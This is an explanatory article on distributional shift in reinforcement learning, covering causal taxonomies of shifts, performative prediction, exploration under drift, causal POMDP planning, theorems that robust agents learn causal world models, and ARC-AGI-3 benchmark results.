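In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Causal-Origin Taxonomy of Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, divided the shifts it can face into internal ones, which the agent drives, and external ones, which the environment drives. Their revised version, *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, classifies shifts by the mechanism that changed. One step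 of interaction involves a state s, an observation o, an action a, the next state s′ and a reward r:

$$p(s,o,a,s',r)=p(s)\,p(o\mid s)\,p(a\mid s,o)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,p(r\mid s,a,s')$$

For a warehouse robot, the five mechanisms could change as follows:

| Mechanism | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Starting state, p(s) at the start | Staff move the charging station |
| Observation, p(o \| s) | A knock tilts the camera |
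| Implementation of the policy, p(a \| s, o) | Engineers compress the network to fit a cheaper chip, which alters some choices |
| Transitions, p(s′ \| s, a) | Worn wheels slip |
| Reward, p(r \| s, a, s′) | The owner increases the penalty for collisions |

If the robot instead learns a better route and starts visiting new aisles, its data change but all five mechanisms stay the same. Wibowo and colleagues don't count this as a shift. It is a shift in the broader sense of any difference between old and new data, and the robot caused it. The robot only needs to learn about the new aisles, whereas with worn wheels it would have to relearn how it moves.

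Acting can reveal changes that can't be detected from observation alone. In one example, an agent starts on the left 70% of the time, and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but the camera now shows a mirror image. The starting images show "left" 70% of the time in both periods, so a detector that compares only those images would find no change. The change becomes obvious when the agent moves left and the camera shows it moving right.

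Robustness to one kind of change is a poor predictor of robustness to another. Wibowo and colleagues compared published results for methods that control a simulated robot hand from images. After large changes in colour, one method, PIE-G, lost about 30% of its original success rate and another, SGQN, lost 64%. After large changes in camera position, PIE-G lost 81% and SGQN lost 43%. These figures are approximate because the researchers read the original success rates off published graphs.

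### When a model changes what it predicts

A prediction can also change its own target. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that expects a customer to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, and define two kinds of solution:

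- A *stable point* is a model with the lowest error on the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model.
- An *optimal point* is the model with the lowest error after deployment, when each alternative is judged on the data that it would itself produce.

Suppose a bank predicts the same default probability θ for every customer, and the actual default rate is 10% + 0.5θ. The bank starts by predicting 0% and retrains after each round:

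| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0% | 10% | 15% | 17.5% | 20% |
| Actual default rate | 10% | 15% | 17.5% | 18.75% | 20% |

The stable point is a prediction of 20%, which matches the default rate after deployment. The mean squared error there is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. In general, a prediction of θ has an error of 0.1 + 0.3θ after deployment, so the optimal prediction is 0%, with an error of 0.10. That prediction is too low, since 10% of customers still default, but the low interest rates that come with it halve the number of defaults compared with the stable point and make outcomes easier to predict.

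The bank couldn't discover this by retraining. On the data it collects at the stable point, predicting 0% gives an error of 0.20, compared with 0.16 for predicting 20%. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes *learning*, which fits the current data better, from *steering*, which changes the data to make it easier to predict. Switching from 20% to 0% worsens the fit to the current data by 0.04, but steering then reduces the error by 0.10.

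Steering happens to help customers here, but it can lower the learner's error without benefiting anyone else. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the optimal model exaggerates the difference between two groups. Its predictions push the groups' outcomes further apart, which makes those outcomes easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

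$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here ε limits how far the data distribution moves when the parameters change by one unit. As a function of the parameters, the loss must curve upwards by at least γ everywhere, and its slope may change by at most β when a data point moves by one unit. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1. For squared error in the bank example, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so the distance halves each round.

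*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the three conditions fails. For example, traffic forecasts can fail to converge because drivers avoid roads with heavy predicted traffic. Suppose a road's actual load is 125% of its capacity minus 1.5 times the predicted load. A forecast of 50% would be correct. But a forecast of 40% produces a load of 65%, and predicting 65% next time produces a load of 27.5%, so the forecasts swing further and further from 50%.

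The basic theory also assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same distribution. Under this assumption, the response to the model is a fixed mechanism, and deploying a new model intervenes on that mechanism's input. A bank needs an extended version of the theory if its customers react slowly or the economy changes for other reasons.

### Why an agent must retest options it rejected

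Once a predictor learns the true outcome, it can calculate how well any other prediction would have done, but an agent usually learns only the reward for the action it took. For example, a bank that rejects a loan applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid.

The simplest example is a *two-armed bandit*, a choice between two slot machines with unknown chances of winning. Machine A pays out 60% of the time and B 40%, so an agent that has tried both settles on A. After 2,000 rounds, B's rate rises to 80%. An agent that plays only A still wins 60% of the time, so no drift detector could find the change in its data. It averages 0.2 fewer wins per round than it would by playing B. If A had got worse instead, the agent would have noticed from its own losses.

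The agent has to keep playing B to find out about it, even though it believes B is the worse machine. Suppose it tests B at regular intervals and switches to B when B's average over the last 40 tests reaches 60%. On average, it switches 20 tests after the change, when half of the 40 results are new.

| Rounds between tests | Wins lost to testing before the change | Wins lost after the change, until the switch | Total |
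|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 4 | 204 |
| 10 | 40 | 36 | 76 |
| 50 | 8 | 196 | 204 |
| No tests | 0 | 400 over the next 2,000 rounds | 400 |

If the machines never changed, the agent could test B less and less often as it became more certain. In a changing environment it has to keep testing, and faster change requires more frequent tests. Even an agent that tests at the best possible rate therefore incurs some dynamic regret.

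### Planning when a mechanism may have changed

Testing at fixed intervals ignores anything the agent knows about what could have changed. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, build this knowledge into planning. A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) is a standard model of an agent that acts without seeing the full state of its environment. In the causal version, the state consists of several variables, each with its own mechanism, and a distribution shift is an intervention σ on some of these mechanisms. The agent keeps a joint belief b(s, σ) about the current state and the shift. After taking action a and observing o′, it updates this belief to

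$$b'(s',\sigma)\ \propto\ O(s',o')\sum_s b(s,\sigma)\prod_i T_i(v_i'\mid \text{causes of } v_i';\sigma)$$

where O says whether the observation is compatible with the new state, and Tᵢ is the mechanism of the i-th variable under shift σ. The action counts among the causes.

Take a delivery rover that thinks there is a 10% chance of ice. When it tries to move, its wheels slip 10% of the time on dry ground and 60% of the time on ice. After two slips in a row, the probability of ice is

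$$\frac{0.1\times0.6^2}{0.1\times0.6^2+0.9\times0.1^2}=80\%$$

Before that test, the rover has to choose between two routes. The fast one is worth 10 on dry ground and −20 on ice, and the slow one is worth 4 on either. If p is the probability of ice, the fast route has an expected value of 10 − 30p. At p = 0.1 this is 7, so the fast route is better. If a perfect test first showed whether there was ice, the rover could take the fast route on dry ground and the slow one on ice, for an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. The rover should therefore give up at most 2.4 in value to run the test.

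The graph of the best value against p is made of straight segments and bends upwards. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove more generally that, for every plan of finite length, the best achievable value is piecewise linear and convex in the joint belief, even when the shift is unknown. Standard planning algorithms for POMDPs rely on this property, so they still apply, although the number of segments can grow very quickly with the length of the plan.

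An agent may be unable to identify a shift even if it knows the distributions before and after it, as Ceriscioli and Mohan show with a coin example. If a fair coin now lands heads 75% of the time, the shift may have turned half of all tails into heads, or it may have turned all tails into heads and half of all heads into tails. The agent could distinguish these shifts by experiment if it could force every toss to be heads before the shift acts. The first shift would then leave 100% heads and the second 50%.

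The method must be given the causal graph, the original mechanisms and a list of possible shifts in advance, whereas the discovery methods described earlier try to recover the graph from observations. The belief update also assumes the shift stays constant while the agent acts, so tracking ongoing drift would require a model of how σ changes. The paper is purely theoretical.

### Must a robust agent have a causal model?

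Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent with low regret across a wide enough range of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. Regret here means the expected reward that the agent loses compared with the best policy for the shifted environment. The theorem assumes that:

- the agent has low regret under every *local intervention* on the environment's variables, meaning a rule that fixes or alters a variable's value without reference to other variables, and under every random mixture of such interventions;
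- the agent also copes with losing some of its inputs, and it knows which shift has occurred;
- its decision doesn't influence the variables that determine its reward, as when a classifier labels an image;
- no single policy is best under every distribution;
- whoever extracts the model knows the reward function.

An optimal agent's policies determine the exact causal graph and probabilities for every variable that influences the reward. If the agent's regret is at most δ, its policies determine an approximation, which may miss weak causal links. The error in this approximation grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The theorem holds for "almost all" environments, excluding only those with finely tuned probabilities or rewards.

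The proof recovers the model from the points at which the agent changes its mind. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates the idea with a choice between two treatments. Suppose treatment 1 works only for patients with some condition Y, treatment 0 works only for patients without it, and we want to know whether exposure X causes Y:

1. Expose everyone to X. The agent chooses treatment 1, so more than half of exposed patients must have Y.
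2. Expose everyone, but also remove Y in a random share of patients, and increase that share until the agent switches to treatment 0. Suppose it switches when 62.5% are left alone.
3. At that point both treatments must work equally often, so 0.625 × P(Y | do(X)) = 0.5, and P(Y | do(X)) = 0.8.
4. Repeat with nobody exposed. If the probability of Y is now only 0.3, X causes Y.

Repeating this for the causes of X, and then for their causes, reveals the rest of the graph. The estimates are less precise if the agent is imperfect. With a regret of up to 0.1, the agent could switch at any point between 56% and 69%, which would put P(Y | do(X)) between 0.73 and 0.89. Richens and Everitt also tested the procedure on 1,000 simulated environments with two hidden variables to measure how the error depends on regret.

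The list of shifts is extremely demanding because it includes interventions on variables that the agent never observes. An agent that handles fewer shifts may need only part of the causal model, so the theorem is compatible with the success of ordinary training in the 16 tasks studied by Nastl and Hardt, each of which included only a few shifts. The theorem also does not imply that predictors restricted to causal inputs are better, because an agent with a full causal model would also use proxies and effects of the outcome whenever it knew that their mechanisms had not changed.

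The sense in which an agent has "learned" the model is also open to dispute. The theorem shows that someone could reconstruct the model from the agent's policies under all the shifts. A huge table listing the best action for every shift would meet the theorem's conditions too, although nothing in the table would look like a causal graph. So the result doesn't establish how a neural network represents its environment or whether it reasons causally.

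The assumption that the agent knows the shift is less of a problem. Richens and Everitt point out that adapting to an unknown shift is harder, so it requires at least the same knowledge. They also acknowledge that training doesn't guarantee a causal model. If it's impossible to tell from the training data whether X causes Y or Y causes X, no algorithm can learn to handle all the shifts.

Later work relaxes several of the assumptions:

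- Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the theorem to agents whose actions affect the environment, such as robots.
- *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar result for agents that can pursue many goals in one fixed environment. Combined with the 2024 theorem, it implies that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.
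- *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends that second result to agents that see only part of the environment or act partly at random. The model that one can extract from a randomising agent is less accurate.
- *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) requires low regret only on average instead of in the worst case. It notes that no such theorem can force an agent to distinguish between states if its goals never depend on the difference.
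- *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that have to infer their situation from their own history, and what their memory must therefore contain.

### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games, tests whether an agent can learn by experimenting. It gives the agent neither the rules nor the goal (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, leading AI models scored below 1%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard test setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

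The size of that gap shows how much the result depends on what the agent can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, when two settings let it keep its earlier reasoning and compress its history when it got too long. With these settings, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official setup.

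Smaller models can also do well with a systematic method. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) built agents on an open-source language model that ran on a single graphics processor without internet access. Each agent tests a hypothesis about the rules with a short series of actions, then records in a file whether it confirmed or rejected the hypothesis. The system scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard without training on the test games.

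ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can learn in unfamiliar environments, not whether it can track drift. An agent can do well by writing down a rule once and relying on it from then on. If the rules drifted, the agent would also have to recheck the rules it had confirmed and retry the ones it had ruled out, as with the second slot machine.
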